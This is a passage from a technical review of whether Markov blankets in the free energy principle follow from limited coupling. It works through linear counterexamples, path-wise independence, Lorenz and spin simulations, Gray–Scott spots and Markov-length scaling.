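The vesicles are the most useful case because they reproduce but are thought not to be agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that if the vesicles scored as strongly agentive, the measurements would be too permissive. That is a sensible way to calibrate a measurement, but it means that a surprising result would count against the measurement and not against the prior opinion that vesicles aren't agents. The *Physarum* case is a more independent test. If disrupting the cell's calcium oscillations impaired its adaptive movement while the external cues were still present, that would be evidence for internal anticipation.

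López-Díaz and Gershenson address Nave's problem of new variables by distinguishing three ways in which a statistical model of an organism can change. The probabilities may change while the variables and their connections stay fixed, the connections may change as well, or the variables themselves may change. Standard methods can represent the first two kinds of change. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that they have no complete mathematics for the third, which open-endedness requires. Proponents of the organisational view have therefore identified a gap in the free energy principle that they have not yet filled.

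### Replies from the free energy side

One reply is that the principle is a method for building models, so it is no objection that stones and clocks qualify. Ramstead and colleagues gave this defence of the principle's breadth, and *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) presents the principle in much the same way.

Friston argued in 2013 that a blanket leads to "a simple form of autopoiesis", and Kirchhoff and colleagues built on that argument. The modest reading of the free energy principle is consistent, but it gives up this more ambitious claim and leaves other theories to determine which things are autonomous. Bruineberg and colleagues argue more generally that claims about real boundaries need philosophical premises beyond the mathematics, and closure could be one such premise.

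Van Es and Kirchhoff, in *Between pebbles and organisms* (2021), take a more conciliatory approach and try to build enactive autonomy into the Markov blanket account. A combined account could keep the mathematics of inference without counting pebbles as agents. The added autonomy would then distinguish organisms from pebbles, which is close to what the enactivists originally wanted.

### Testing for closure

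A clear advantage of the Markov blanket criterion is that it has a settled measure. Once someone has chosen the variables and knows their joint distribution, conditional mutual information measures, in nats, how closely they satisfy the blanket condition. Organisational closure has no equally settled measure, and its definition leaves much open.

Two cells in separate dishes, counted together, satisfy the definition of closure, because each of their processes depends on another in the set and supports another. Requiring every process to depend, directly or indirectly, on every other would exclude the pair. But over many generations, this stricter rule would make a fig tree and the wasps that pollinate it a single closed system, because the wasps breed only in figs and each lineage keeps the other going. Counting the tree as an agent in its own right requires a further rule about how strong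 or how quick the dependence must be.

Timescale also matters within a single organism. Over one minute, most of a cell's enzymes, like a thermostat's wires, do not need replacing. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that an investigator has to choose the variables, timescales, disturbances and boundaries, and they treat any claim of closure as a hypothesis about a particular system at a stated scale. Someone looking for Markov blankets has much the same freedom, as the lattice showed, so conditional independence is precise only after the important choices have been made.

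The two tests also need different evidence. Records of a system's behaviour may be enough to estimate conditional independence, but they can't by themselves show that one part produces another. To show that, researchers have to remove or block a process and see whether the others decline. Biologists can do this to a cell by stopping it from making a particular enzyme. For a school of fish or a city, it is much less clear which process to block or how long to wait for an effect.

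## Whether limited coupling guarantees a blanket

A membrane or a wall stops most outside things from acting directly on what lies behind it. Does it also make the inside statistically independent of the outside, given the state of the barrier? Friston's 2013 paper defined the blanket by limited coupling and later papers defined it by this conditional independence, so it matters a good deal whether one implies the other.

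Two iron pans sit on a large hotplate whose temperature varies at random. The pans don't touch, and both are too small to affect the hotplate. Each pan follows the hotplate's temperature with a lag of about ten minutes, and draughts add further random changes. Someone who knows only the hotplate's present temperature finds that one pan is hotter than expected. The likely reason is that the hotplate was hotter a few minutes ago, in which case the other pan is probably hotter than expected too. The pans don't affect each other, even indirectly, but both their temperatures depend on the hotplate's past temperatures, which can't be worked out from its present one.

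To put numbers on this, take ten minutes as the unit of time and let each temperature be a departure from its average:

- rate of change of hotplate s = −s + noise
- rate of change of one pan η = −η + s + noise
- rate of change of the other pan μ = −μ + s + noise

The noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 2 per unit of time. The coupling condition holds with one pan as the outside, the other as the inside and the hotplate as a sensory state. The pans' temperatures have a correlation of 1/3, or 0.059 nats of mutual information. Conditioning on the hotplate's present temperature lowers the correlation to 0.2 and the mutual information to 0.020 nats, so the pans' temperatures remain dependent.

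### Zeros in two matrices

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, use linear systems with Gaussian noise to prove that neither condition implies the other. Each entry in the drift matrix J gives how strongly the column's variable affects the rate of change of the row's variable. The coupling condition requires the entries for the four forbidden influences to be zero. The independence condition requires a zero in the inverse covariance matrix H, in the entry for the external and internal states.

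One of their counterexamples has a single variable in each group. With the variables in the order η, s, a, μ, its drift matrix is

J = −1/3 × [[3, 2, 2, 0], [2, 3, 2, 0], [0, 2, 3, 2], [0, 2, 2, 3]]

The zeros are where the coupling condition requires them. With independent noise of the same strength as before, the steady-state density has

H = 1/255 × [[236, 127, 93, −36], [127, 274, 206, 93], [93, 206, 274, 127], [−36, 93, 127, 236]]

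(The paper prints one of the 93s with a minus sign, but H has to be symmetric.) The corner entry is −36 instead of zero, so the external and internal states are still correlated conditional on both blanket states. That correlation is 36/236, about 0.15, which corresponds to 0.012 nats of mutual information. Without conditioning, the correlation is 0.44, or 0.108 nats. Conditioning on the blanket states therefore removes about nine-tenths of the dependence.

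For the converse, Biehl and colleagues set every permitted influence to −1/2 and every forbidden one to about −0.08. The corner entry of H is then exactly zero, so the statistics alone would indicate a perfect blanket, even though the inside and outside act on each other directly.

In their reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston and colleagues concede that the non-equivalence is "generally true". They restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both conditions, which leaves open which systems do.

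### Circulating flow

Friston's 2013 derivation split the flow into a climbing part and a circling part, and the literature calls the circling part *solenoidal*. For a linear system the split is

J = −(Γ + R) H

where Γ holds the noise strengths and R describes the circulation. R is antisymmetric, meaning that its entry for the pair (η, a) is minus its entry for (a, η). If there is no circulation and the noises are independent, J and H have their zeros in the same places, and the coupling condition does give a blanket. The three-variable Gaussian chain was a case of this, with J = −H. Statisticians outside the debate have noticed the same thing. *Graphical modeling of stochastic processes driven by correlated errors* (2020) points out that a symmetric drift matrix gives matching zeros when the noises are independent and equal, but that it is easy to find an asymmetric one for which H has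 no zeros to speak of.

In the counterexample, R has entries of −1/8 for (η, s) and 3/8 for (η, a). Written out, the drift from the inside to the outside is

−( H_ημ + R_ηs H_sμ + R_ηa H_aμ ) = −( −0.141 − 0.046 + 0.187 ) = 0

There is no direct influence, but only because the dependence in the density and the circulation cancel.

An obvious remedy is to rule out circulation between the groups, as the 2013 paper did implicitly. Biehl and colleagues show what this does to the partition. Without such circulation each entry of J is a multiple of the matching entry of H, and because H is symmetric, every influence between two groups has to run both ways or not at all. The surroundings may not act directly on the active states, so the active states can't act directly on the surroundings either. By the same reasoning the senses can't act directly on the interior. What remains is a chain:

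external ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ internal

In the cell, the membrane could affect the interior only by way of the actin filaments, and the filaments could affect the surroundings only by way of the membrane. It is hard to see why one would still call these variables "sensory" and "active", since the interior now gets its information from the active states. (Biehl and colleagues state the result while allowing circulation between sensory and active states, but the chain follows only if that is absent too.)

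Friston and colleagues prefer a looser rule. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* forbids circulation between the pair (external, sensory) and the pair (active, internal), but allows it within each pair. For instance, an eardrum may oscillate with the air around it, and a pattern generator in the nervous system may drive the muscles that breathe. Friston had stated a similar requirement in 2019. Under this rule, limited coupling does guarantee a blanket in linear systems. The coupling condition puts zeros in J for the influence of μ on η and on s. The rule makes those two entries equal to an invertible matrix times the matching entries of H, so the entries of H must also be zero. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) works out the conditions in more detail and extends them to nonlinear systems in which the circulation between two states depends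 only on those two states.

The rule also avoids the chain, because active states can now act directly on the outside, but it is still very restrictive. With one variable in each group and equal noise, the formula for J requires the sensory and active states to influence each other equally. Every influence across the divide is also proportional to that shared strength, so if the membrane had no direct effect on the filaments, the two pairs would be disconnected. Having a membrane does not ensure that a cell satisfies this equality.

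The commentary *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that it is not entirely faithful to the principle to treat the absence of circulation as a strict sign that something is a system. This objection protects the principle from some counterexamples, but it leaves open what else would ensure that the independence condition holds.

### The lemma of 2013

The 2013 paper's argument requires a free energy lemma as well as a blanket. The lemma is that there is a belief q(η | μ), which depends only on the internal state, such that the internal and active states move down the gradient of the free energy built from that belief. Biehl and colleagues found that the lemma fails even if the coupling and independence conditions both hold.

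In the simplest counterexample, an active state a influences the external state with strength 1/2, and there are no other influences between variables. Given the blanket, the best guess for the external state is a/4. The lemma requires the divergence between the belief q and the posterior over the external state to stay constant as a changes. But q depends only on the internal state μ, so it stays fixed while the posterior shifts with a, and no choice of q can satisfy the lemma.

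In other systems the lemma holds and the belief is worthless. In a chain η – s – a – μ whose neighbours influence each other with strength 1/2, the posterior for η has mean s/2 and variance 1. Suppose the "belief" is a Gaussian with variance 1 whose mean is always 10. Its divergence from the posterior is

½ (10 − s/2)²

which contains neither a nor μ. Its gradients with respect to the active and internal states are therefore zero, which is all the lemma asks for. Yet when s = 0 the belief is 50 nats away from the posterior. The 2013 proof had gone wrong by inferring from the zero gradients that the divergence was at its minimum, and then that the minimum was zero. A function that doesn't depend on a variable has a zero gradient in it everywhere.

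*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* calls the unlimited divergence "unremarkable" and relates it to the difference between exact and approximate inference. This is a fair point about Bayesian methods in general, but it doesn't restore the 2013 conclusion that the internal states appear to have solved the inference problem.

Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples to the lemma don't apply to the later versions, which make the different proposal that the *most likely* internal state given the blanket encodes the belief. But they doubt the interpretation of this proposal. The most likely internal state is a function of the blanket states, so it can't carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and the actual internal state may differ from it much of the time. They leave open whether the remaining formal problems can be repaired. The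 counterexamples also don't affect models in which a programmer builds in an agent that minimises free energy, because those models don't rely on the lemma.

### How rare blankets are in linear systems

A few counterexamples might be freaks. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* therefore examines a whole class of linear systems. Each variable returns to its average at rate 1, the noises are independent and equal, and the variables influence each other weakly through a matrix C, so that J = −I + C. The review then expands H in powers of the couplings. Under the coupling condition with noise of unit strength, the corner entry begins

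H_ημ = −¼ ( C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa ) + smaller terms

with sums over variables if a group has several. Each product multiplies the effect of a blanket variable on the outside by its effect on the inside. This is what happened with the pans: a blanket variable that acts on both sides leaves traces of its past in both.

A common effect, meaning a variable that both sides act on, contributes a term of the opposite sign to that of a common cause. In the three-variable chain, b was equally a common cause and a common effect, so the two terms cancelled. The four-way partition forbids common effects, which removes the term that could have cancelled the one from a common cause.

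The formula has no first-order term, so the review says that the blanket condition holds to a first approximation when coupling is weak. This is only weak support for a blanket, because to first order the inside and outside are uncorrelated even without conditioning on it. If every permitted influence between groups has strength 0.1, the correlation is about 0.015 before conditioning on the blanket and 0.005 afterwards. The remaining dependence is only about 0.00001 nats, but that is about a ninth of the original, and weakening the coupling further doesn't reduce this fraction.

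The review does not quantify its "very narrow space of parameters", but for exact blankets that space has zero volume. The corner entry of H is a ratio of polynomials in the couplings, and it is non-zero for some permitted couplings, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume. Permitted couplings drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore have zero probability of producing an exact blanket.

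Exact blankets do exist when the couplings have special structure. One case is a system in which every influence between two groups has an equal influence in return. According to the review, this is implausible for living things, which regulate their exchanges of matter and energy through highly asymmetric interactions. Another case, at least for weak coupling, is a circular loop in which each group acts only on the next. The thermostat that met the definition of a strange particle is such a loop. If every part has the same amount of noise, the independence condition holds exactly. Doubling the heater's effect on the room then creates a dependence of about 0.0008 nats without adding or removing any influence, so the wiring alone doesn't determine whether the thermostat has a blanket.

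In a later commentary, *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) trace the mistaken intuition that limited coupling guarantees a blanket to Pearl's networks, which have no loops and don't represent time. They expect blankets to be "highly unusual" in living systems, which have loops and change over time.

Heins and Da Costa reply that "rare" means nothing until one specifies how the couplings are distributed. This is a good point, and much of the disagreement depends on it. In the simplified account, Friston and colleagues define sparse coupling so that the dependence and the circulation must each be zero, and they set aside as "edge cases" systems in which non-zero terms cancel. If H and R were drawn at random, such cancellations would almost never happen. But a membrane puts zeros in J, and for a typical J with those zeros, the terms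 have to cancel, as they did in the counterexample. The stricter definition therefore assumes much of what the membrane was supposed to explain. Heins and Da Costa suggest that both matrices become sparse in large systems with local interactions, which needs testing on such systems.

### From states to histories

The main reply is to consider whole paths instead of values at a single moment. This gives a much stronger result, and the proof is short.

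Cut time into small steps. Over one step each group of variables moves according to its flow and its own noise. Since the noises are independent, the probability of the next values (marked with a prime) is a product:

p(η′ | η, s, a) × p(s′ | η, s, a) × p(a′ | s, a, μ) × p(μ′ | s, a, μ)

No factor contains both η and μ, so the probability of a whole history splits into two groups of factors, one external and one internal. Once the blanket path and the starting values are fixed, the two groups share no variable, so the external and internal paths are independent.

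The three-variable chain breaks the one-way rules, so it has a blanket for states but not for paths. The pans follow the rules and have a blanket for paths but not for states. The proof doesn't require linear equations, a steady state or any restriction on circulation, so none of the counterexamples above affects it.

In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) distinguish *time-synchronous* blankets, which consist of the sensory and active states at one moment, from *time-unrolled* blankets, which include the history of those states. They argue that there is rarely any reason to expect a time-synchronous blanket and often reason to expect there won't be one, whereas a time-unrolled blanket requires only mild assumptions. Biehl was also lead author on the technical critique, so critics and defenders more or less agree on this point.

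Memory is the clearest reason to expect time-synchronous blankets to fail. Suppose someone put their keys in a drawer yesterday and is now asleep. Their brain state carries information about where the keys are, but the present state of their eyes, skin and muscles does not. A complete record of what their eyes and hands did yesterday would explain the correlation between brain and keys. Time-synchronous blankets therefore fail for exactly the systems that carry information forward in time, which include most candidates for agency.

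### What the history costs

The amount of history needed depends on how long past events keep affecting the two sides. For the pans, a record of the hotplate's temperature over the last ten minutes reduces the remaining dependence from 0.020 nats to about 0.0005, and a twenty-minute record reduces it to about 0.00001. For the sleeper, the record has to go back to yesterday, and for a childhood memory it has to cover decades.

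A record that starts too late leaves out whatever the inside and the outside already shared when it began. The proof deals with this by fixing the starting values, but these include values for the inside and the outside, which are not part of the blanket. In their simplified account, Friston and colleagues instead assume that the starting states are independent given the blanket. This brings back the independence condition for states and its restrictions on circulation. The alternative is to require that the effects of the system's starting state eventually disappear, and that the record is long enough for this to happen.

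Independence between histories is also hard to test. Recording two blanket variables once a second for an hour gives 7,200 numbers, and estimating a conditional mutual information would require a great many such recordings. Statisticians have a more practical notion, *local independence*. A variable X is locally independent of Y if Y's past doesn't improve predictions of X's next small change, given the pasts of the variables already used to predict it. *Graphical continuous Lyapunov models* (2020) notes that a missing influence in the drift matrix implies local independence. A researcher could therefore check the blanket one step at a time, but this amounts to checking the coupling condition directly, and the independence of paths then follows without further evidence.

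This makes the path version true of many things. The simplified account takes the independence of internal and external paths as a "necessary and sufficient condition for something to exist", meaning that it can be told apart from everything else. Any division with the same pattern of missing influences meets this condition. In the lattice of spins, all 8,836 overlapping patches still qualify, and the agents no longer have to take turns or trust each other equally, as long as each agent's random choices are independent of the others'. Moving to paths makes the inference from coupling to independence valid, but only because the conclusion then adds little to the premise.

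### What would settle it

The general mathematical question is settled. For states, *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (2024) gives a theorem that captures every conditional independence that holds for all drifts with a given pattern of zeros. The four-way pattern can't guarantee that inside and outside are independent given the blanket, because a single counterexample rules this out. If a real system has a momentary blanket, it must result from the strengths of the system's couplings or from its noise.

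Whether a particular cell has a blanket can be tested by measurement. An experimenter could record variables inside the cell, on its surface and in the fluid around it, and estimate how much information the interior carries about the fluid, given the surface at that moment. They could then repeat the estimate with the last second of the surface's history included, then the last minute, and so on. Each side of the debate would first have to state how many nats of dependence it considers negligible. If the dependence is negligible from the start, the simpler theory of states is good enough for that cell, regardless of the counterexamples. If it becomes negligible only as more history is included, the cell has a blanket only in the time-unrolled sense, and the length of history required is a measure of its memory. If it levels off above zero, either something reaches the interior without passing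 through the recorded surface, or the interior and the fluid share a source of noise.

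## Whether simulated systems, small and large, have blankets

The counterexamples to the claim that limited coupling guarantees a blanket were linear systems with a handful of variables. Living things are large and nonlinear, so defenders of the free energy principle can fairly ask for a better test. Simulations provide one because the researcher writes the equations and so knows which variables don't directly influence each other. The researcher can then measure how much the internal and external states still depend on each other, given the state of the blanket at the same moment.

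Aguilera and colleagues tested two standard nonlinear models, each with six variables, for Markov blankets. Both had limited coupling, and neither had a blanket when out of equilibrium.

### Two coupled Lorenz systems

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid, consists of three equations whose solution never settles down or repeats itself. Plotted in three dimensions, its path looks like a pair of butterfly wings. Aguilera and colleagues joined two copies through their first variables. In the notation of the four-way partition, one copy runs as follows:

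- rate of change of s = 10(η₁ − ½s − ½a)
- rate of change of η₁ = 32s − η₁ − sη₂
- rate of change of η₂ = sη₁ − (8/3)η₂

The other copy has the same equations with s and a exchanged, and with μ₁ and μ₂ in place of η₁ and η₂. Each copy affects the other only through s and a, so the coupling condition holds.

They started 10 million trajectories from random points, divided each of the six dimensions into 25 bins, which gives 244 million cells, and estimated the conditional mutual information from the number of trajectories in each cell. The estimate was positive for the coupled pair and close to zero for an uncoupled pair. The uncoupled pair is an important control because spreading 10 million trajectories over so many cells can make variables look dependent when they are not.

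Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, had earlier found a blanket in a similar pair, but only after replacing the Lorenz equations with an approximation. They fitted a new system whose motion resembles the original's at a set of sample points and whose steady-state density is Gaussian. Its inverse covariance matrix had zeros between internal and external states, so the fitted system had a blanket. They said they were not claiming a blanket for the original pair.

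A Gaussian can represent only the kind of dependence that shows up as correlation. In the fitted system, for example, η₂ is independent of s and η₁. In the original it can't be. At steady state the averages of η₂ and of its square stop changing, and from the third equation this requires

covariance of sη₁ with η₂ = (8/3) × variance of η₂

which is positive. This dependence lies on one side of the blanket, but a Gaussian approximation can lose a dependence across the blanket in the same way.

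The coupling draws s and a together in the equations of Friston and colleagues but pushes them apart in those of Aguilera and colleagues. Even with the first kind of coupling, the pair would probably still lack a blanket. Friston and colleagues wanted the copies to synchronise, and in a noiseless pair that synchronised perfectly, μ₁ would always equal η₁. The path passes through the same value of s with different values of η₁, so μ₁ would carry information about η₁ that the blanket doesn't.

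### Six spins

The second model has six spins, each up or down, which change one at a time. A spin tends to line up with the weighted sum of the spins that influence it. No link joins the inside spins to the outside ones. Six spins have only 64 arrangements, so Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the steady-state probabilities exactly.

If linked spins influence each other equally, the system reaches an equilibrium in which every change happens as often as its reverse. The energy is then the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the inside and the blanket and one that depends only on the blanket and the outside, so the blanket is exact.

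Aguilera and colleagues then drew 10,000 sets of random, unequal couplings. They measured distance from equilibrium by entropy production, which is zero if a recording of the system can't be told apart from the same recording played backwards, and grows as the two become easier to distinguish. The conditional mutual information rose with entropy production, most noticeably around the transition between ordered and disordered spins. Part of this rise may be due to temperature, which they also varied, because spins barely affect each other when it is high enough. But the model with equal couplings kept an exact blanket at every temperature, so the unequal couplings do cause the blanket to fail.

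*Markov length can diverge in systems whose universal physics is spatially Markovian* (Chen and Grover, 2026) explains the trend. It starts from an equilibrium system with an exact blanket and adds a small push of strength ε that drives the system out of equilibrium. This creates a dependence across the blanket that is proportional to ε², to leading order. A slight departure from equilibrium therefore weakens the blanket very little, and doubling the departure weakens it about four times as much. Organisms stay alive by burning fuel, and one would have to measure how far this drives them from equilibrium in the relevant variables.

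### The argument from many variables

Six variables may be too few for a blanket. Friston and colleagues had already conjectured that, in a nonlinear system with enough variables, two variables are conditionally independent, given the rest, if one of them doesn't directly influence the other. They call this the sparse coupling conjecture, and they grant that exceptions predominate in linear systems.

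Two papers of 2022 try to support the conjecture, and both start from the cancellation seen in the linear counterexamples. Take an external variable i and an internal variable j with no direct influence of j on i. If the noise has unit strength, the entry of the inverse covariance matrix H that links them is

H_ij = −Σ R_it H_tj

where R describes the circulating flow and the sum runs over every variable t other than i. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, calls this sum the *blanket index* of the pair. (The sign depends on how one defines R.) It is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent, provided the steady-state density is Gaussian. In the four-variable counterexample of Biehl and colleagues it comes to 0.141.

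Heins and Da Costa base their argument on local coupling. If each variable circulates with only a few neighbours and depends statistically on only a few, the lists R_i and H_j are mostly zeros. As the lists grow longer, their non-zero entries become less likely to fall in the same places. If each list has four non-zero entries in random places, the chance that none coincide is about 7% with 10 places, 85% with 100 and 98% with 1,000.

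In a real object, though, the places are not random. An inside variable and an outside variable on either side of the same patch of membrane have the same neighbours however large the rest of the system is. A larger system has more pairs that are far apart, but few people doubted that those were nearly independent. A mostly empty H is already a list of conditional independences, so assuming one means assuming a good part of the conclusion. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems have matrices like these.

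Sakthivadivel's argument is statistical. It treats each product R_it H_tj as a random quantity with an average of zero, independent of the other products and never larger than some bound h. The justification for the zero average is that large things change slowly compared with the fast jostling at their edges, so that most of the circulation disappears from a description on the slower timescale. The argument also assumes a quadratic potential, meaning that −ln p is a quadratic function of the variables, as in a Gaussian. For a system of n variables, dividing the index by its greatest possible value, h(n − 1), gives a normalised index X, and a standard inequality for averages then yields

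P(|X| > ε) < 2 exp(−½(n − 1)ε²)

The bound shrinks very fast as n grows. With ε set at 0.1, the bound for all pairs of ten inside and ten outside variables together falls below 1% at about 2,000 variables.

In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) treats this as a mathematical proof of the conjecture and concludes that essentially all systems have blankets in the limit of many variables. Ramstead and colleagues also hold that blankets are ubiquitous in large systems.

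### What "approximate" permits

The theorem is about the wrong quantity, because X is the average of the products, while their sum determines the dependence between inside and outside. The average of many independent terms centred on zero shrinks as terms are added, but the sum does not.

For example, given the hotplate's present temperature, the temperatures of the two pans on it share 0.020 nats of information. Adding 1,000 thermometers in another building to the list of variables raises the greatest possible index about 500-fold, so the normalised index falls by the same factor, even though the pans still share 0.020 nats. Sakthivadivel concedes that the proof establishes only "relative" blanketedness, meaning a small index for a system of that size.

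In Sakthivadivel's account, a "weak" blanket also lets material pass freely between inside and outside, as long as the variables that someone wants to measure stay separate on the timescale that interests them. This suits organisms, which eat and excrete. Ramstead suggests that it might suit candle flames too, although Friston had denied in 2013 that a flame has a blanket. Nobody in this exchange says how small an index has to be, or how many nats of dependence an approximate blanket may leave.

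An approximate blanket could still be useful. If the internal states carry only 0.001 nats of information about the outside that the blanket doesn't, describing the beliefs they encode using the blanket alone loses almost nothing. But that amount has to be measured for each system and boundary.

### Chemical spots that divide

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, made such a measurement in a system with about two million variables. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spreading over a surface. A steady supply feeds the first, u, and the second, v, converts it into more of itself while also decaying:

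- rate of change of u = D_u∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
- rate of change of v = D_v∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, uv² is the reaction, and F and k set the rates of supply and decay. In 1993, Pearson first described how v, at certain rates, gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for u and die. The spots are a good test case because they form without being drawn in by hand, have edges, persist and reproduce.

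A program outlined every spot in 500 snapshots of one long run on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points. This gave 96,315 observations, many of which were of the same spot at different times. The internal state was the average of v in the spot's core, and the external state was the average of v in a ring just outside the spot, about as wide as the spot's radius. For the blanket, Pearson used the net flux of each chemical across the outline. The first chemical always flowed in and the second out, which loosely resembles sensing and acting.

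The inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information without conditioning and 0.130 nats given the flux, so conditioning on the proposed blanket made them more dependent. The increase appeared in all 20 subsamples that Pearson averaged. Conditioning instead on the concentrations of the two chemicals at the boundary gave 0.061 nats, about a fifth less than with no conditioning.

Linear correlation alone would have missed the increase. When Pearson used it to measure the dependence between inside and outside, controlling for the main component of the flux removed about 38% of their shared variance. Three further sets of runs, 2,500 in all, gave between 38% and 40%. By that measure the flux looks like a leaky blanket. Only the conditional mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, showed that conditioning on both fluxes makes inside and outside more dependent.

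### Why flux is a collider

Like the burglar alarm, flux is a collider, the statistical term for a common effect. Diffusion depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides of an edge, so the inside and the outside both affect the flux. Someone who knows the difference and then learns one concentration can work out the other.

For example, suppose the inside and outside concentrations were independent, each with a variance of 1, and the flux was their difference plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Conditioning on the flux would then give the two concentrations a correlation of 0.5 and raise their mutual information from zero to 0.144 nats.

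Flux doesn't qualify as a sensory or an active state because both sides influence it directly. The rise to 0.130 nats therefore shows the risk of choosing a blanket by intuition, but it doesn't refute partitions that obey the one-way rules. The boundary concentration is a fairer choice because chemicals pass through the boundary on their way in and out, but conditioning on it still left four-fifths of the dependence.

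That figure also has a weakness, because Pearson reduced the interior, the exterior and the boundary to a few averages each. Averaging the interior and the exterior can only hide dependence between them, so for a given blanket the true figure can't be lower. But averaging the blanket itself could make the figure too high. Two spots with the same average concentration at the edge may have quite different edges, and a complete record of every boundary point might separate inside from outside better than the averages did.

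Pearson checked several other explanations, including crowding, spot size and differences between lineages, but none accounted for the dependence. A second method of outlining the spots gave a similar rise in dependence after conditioning on flux, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats, but a linear correlation only about a third as strong. The linear dependence was also about four times stronger in older spots than in the youngest third, so a spot acquires it with age rather than inheriting it from its parent.

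### Thick bands and empty disks

Pearson then asked how much of the surroundings the blanket had to include to make the inside independent of what lay beyond. The blanket now consisted of the flux and averages over a band around the spot, and the external state was the concentration in a shell just outside that band. As a control, Pearson repeated the measurement on disks of the same size that contained no spot.

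| Band width in grid points | None (flux alone) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

(True values can't be negative, so the negative ones are estimation error. With flux alone, the figure for spots is higher than the earlier 0.130 nats because Pearson measured the exterior in a slightly different way.)

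A spot's radius is about 21 grid points, so a band about one radius thick is enough. At every greater width, the remaining dependence is 0.005 nats or less. Some of the fall may be due to distance alone, because widening the band also moves the outer shell further away, and Pearson found that the dependence weakens with distance. Still, the band is a good approximate blanket.

But the empty disks have blankets too, and theirs are thinner. Anything that spreads by diffusion has to pass through the neighbouring region first, so a thick enough band around any patch will serve as a blanket. The spots differ only in needing about eight more grid points of band than empty space does. If anything, they are less neatly separated from their surroundings than the gaps between them are, so looking for bad blankets would be a better way to find this simulation's organism-like parts than looking for good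 ones.

### A free energy curve that looked right

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, to see how it would behave in a system without a thin blanket. The hidden cause was the concentration outside, the observations were the two fluxes, and the "belief" was a Gaussian centred on the best linear prediction of the outside from the inside. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as Pearson had originally hypothesised. This result could have been used to support a claim that the spots perform inference.

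The control was the average squared difference between a spot's profile and that of a typical spot, which involves no beliefs. Its curve was almost the same as the free energy's, with a correlation of 0.934. They matched because the divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior had a median of only 0.010 nats, so the free energy almost equalled the surprisal of the flux. The free energy therefore measured how unusual a spot's flux was, and spots that are about to divide are unusual by most measures. Spot size also accounts for some of the agreement. Across single observations, the correlation between the two quantities was 0.863, and it fell to 0.71 once Pearson allowed for the spots' radius.

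The equations for u and v contain no term for a belief, and one can calculate this free energy in the same way whether or not anything is performing inference. A well-behaved free energy curve from a brain or a cell culture needs the same kind of control before it counts as evidence.

Pearson notes several limits on the results. They come from one model at one setting of its rates, and they concern a single moment, although a blanket may more naturally involve history. The model has no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes some. The outlines depend on the concentrations themselves, which could introduce some dependence. Pearson concludes that a thin blanket at the boundary fails in this system, not that no blanket exists.

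### Thickness matters more than the number of variables

Even in the simulation with two million variables, the spots had no thin blanket, and when a band of modest thickness counted as a blanket, everything had one. Recent work in physics suggests that this is typical of large systems with local interactions.

Wang, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Scaling of Conditional Mutual Information in Classical Stochastic Dynamics*, use the *Markov length* to describe how thick a buffer has to be. If the dependence across the buffer falls exponentially as the buffer thickens, the Markov length is the added thickness that reduces it by a factor of about 2.7. At equilibrium with short-range forces, a buffer wider than the range of the forces separates the two sides exactly. Chen and Grover show that in a system slightly out of equilibrium, the dependence still falls exponentially, at least to leading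 order, if disturbances die away at a rate that doesn't depend on the system's size and information travels through the system at a limited speed.

This result supports approximate blankets, but its conditions do not always hold. Near a critical point, where a system is about to change phase, disturbances die away slowly and the dependence has a long tail. The same can happen away from critical points if the system conserves something that spreads by diffusion. In one model that Chen and Grover solved on a grid of 128 by 128 points, the dependence falls as the inverse sixth power of the buffer's thickness. The Markov length is infinite because the tail is not exponential, but doubling the thickness still cuts the dependence to 1/64 of its value.

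In the same model, doubling both the width of the inner region and the thickness of the buffer, while keeping the grid the same, reduces the dependence to about a quarter of its previous value. A large object with a proportionately thick boundary therefore has a better blanket than a small one. This makes one version of the reply from size defensible, but that version doesn't apply to a large object with a boundary one molecule thick.

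The Markov length can also grow over time, as it did when Wang and colleagues simulated particles on a line that wander and destroy each other in pairs. The survivors grow further apart, and the Markov length grows with the distance between them, roughly as the square root of the elapsed time. A buffer that is thick enough at first will later be too thin, although the overall dependence also weakens. In a related model where particles can disappear singly, the Markov length soon stops growing. Both models have the same number of variables, so the difference comes from how the particles interact.

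None of this work covers the chemical spots directly. Chen and Grover's general formula is for systems close to equilibrium, but the reaction in the Gray–Scott model runs only one way, which puts it very far from equilibrium. Pearson's bands worked there anyway, which is encouraging.

### An experiment on size

Nobody has directly tested the prediction made by the argument from many variables. A test would add more and more variables elsewhere in the system while keeping the blanket and the couplings near it the same, and would measure the dependence in nats without dividing by the size of the system. If the argument is right, the dependence should fall towards zero. If the blanket's thickness matters rather than the number of variables, the dependence should level off at a value that the nearby couplings determine, and only a thicker blanket should reduce it further. The pans and the thermometers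 suggest the second outcome, but a linear example with unrelated variables is an easy case.

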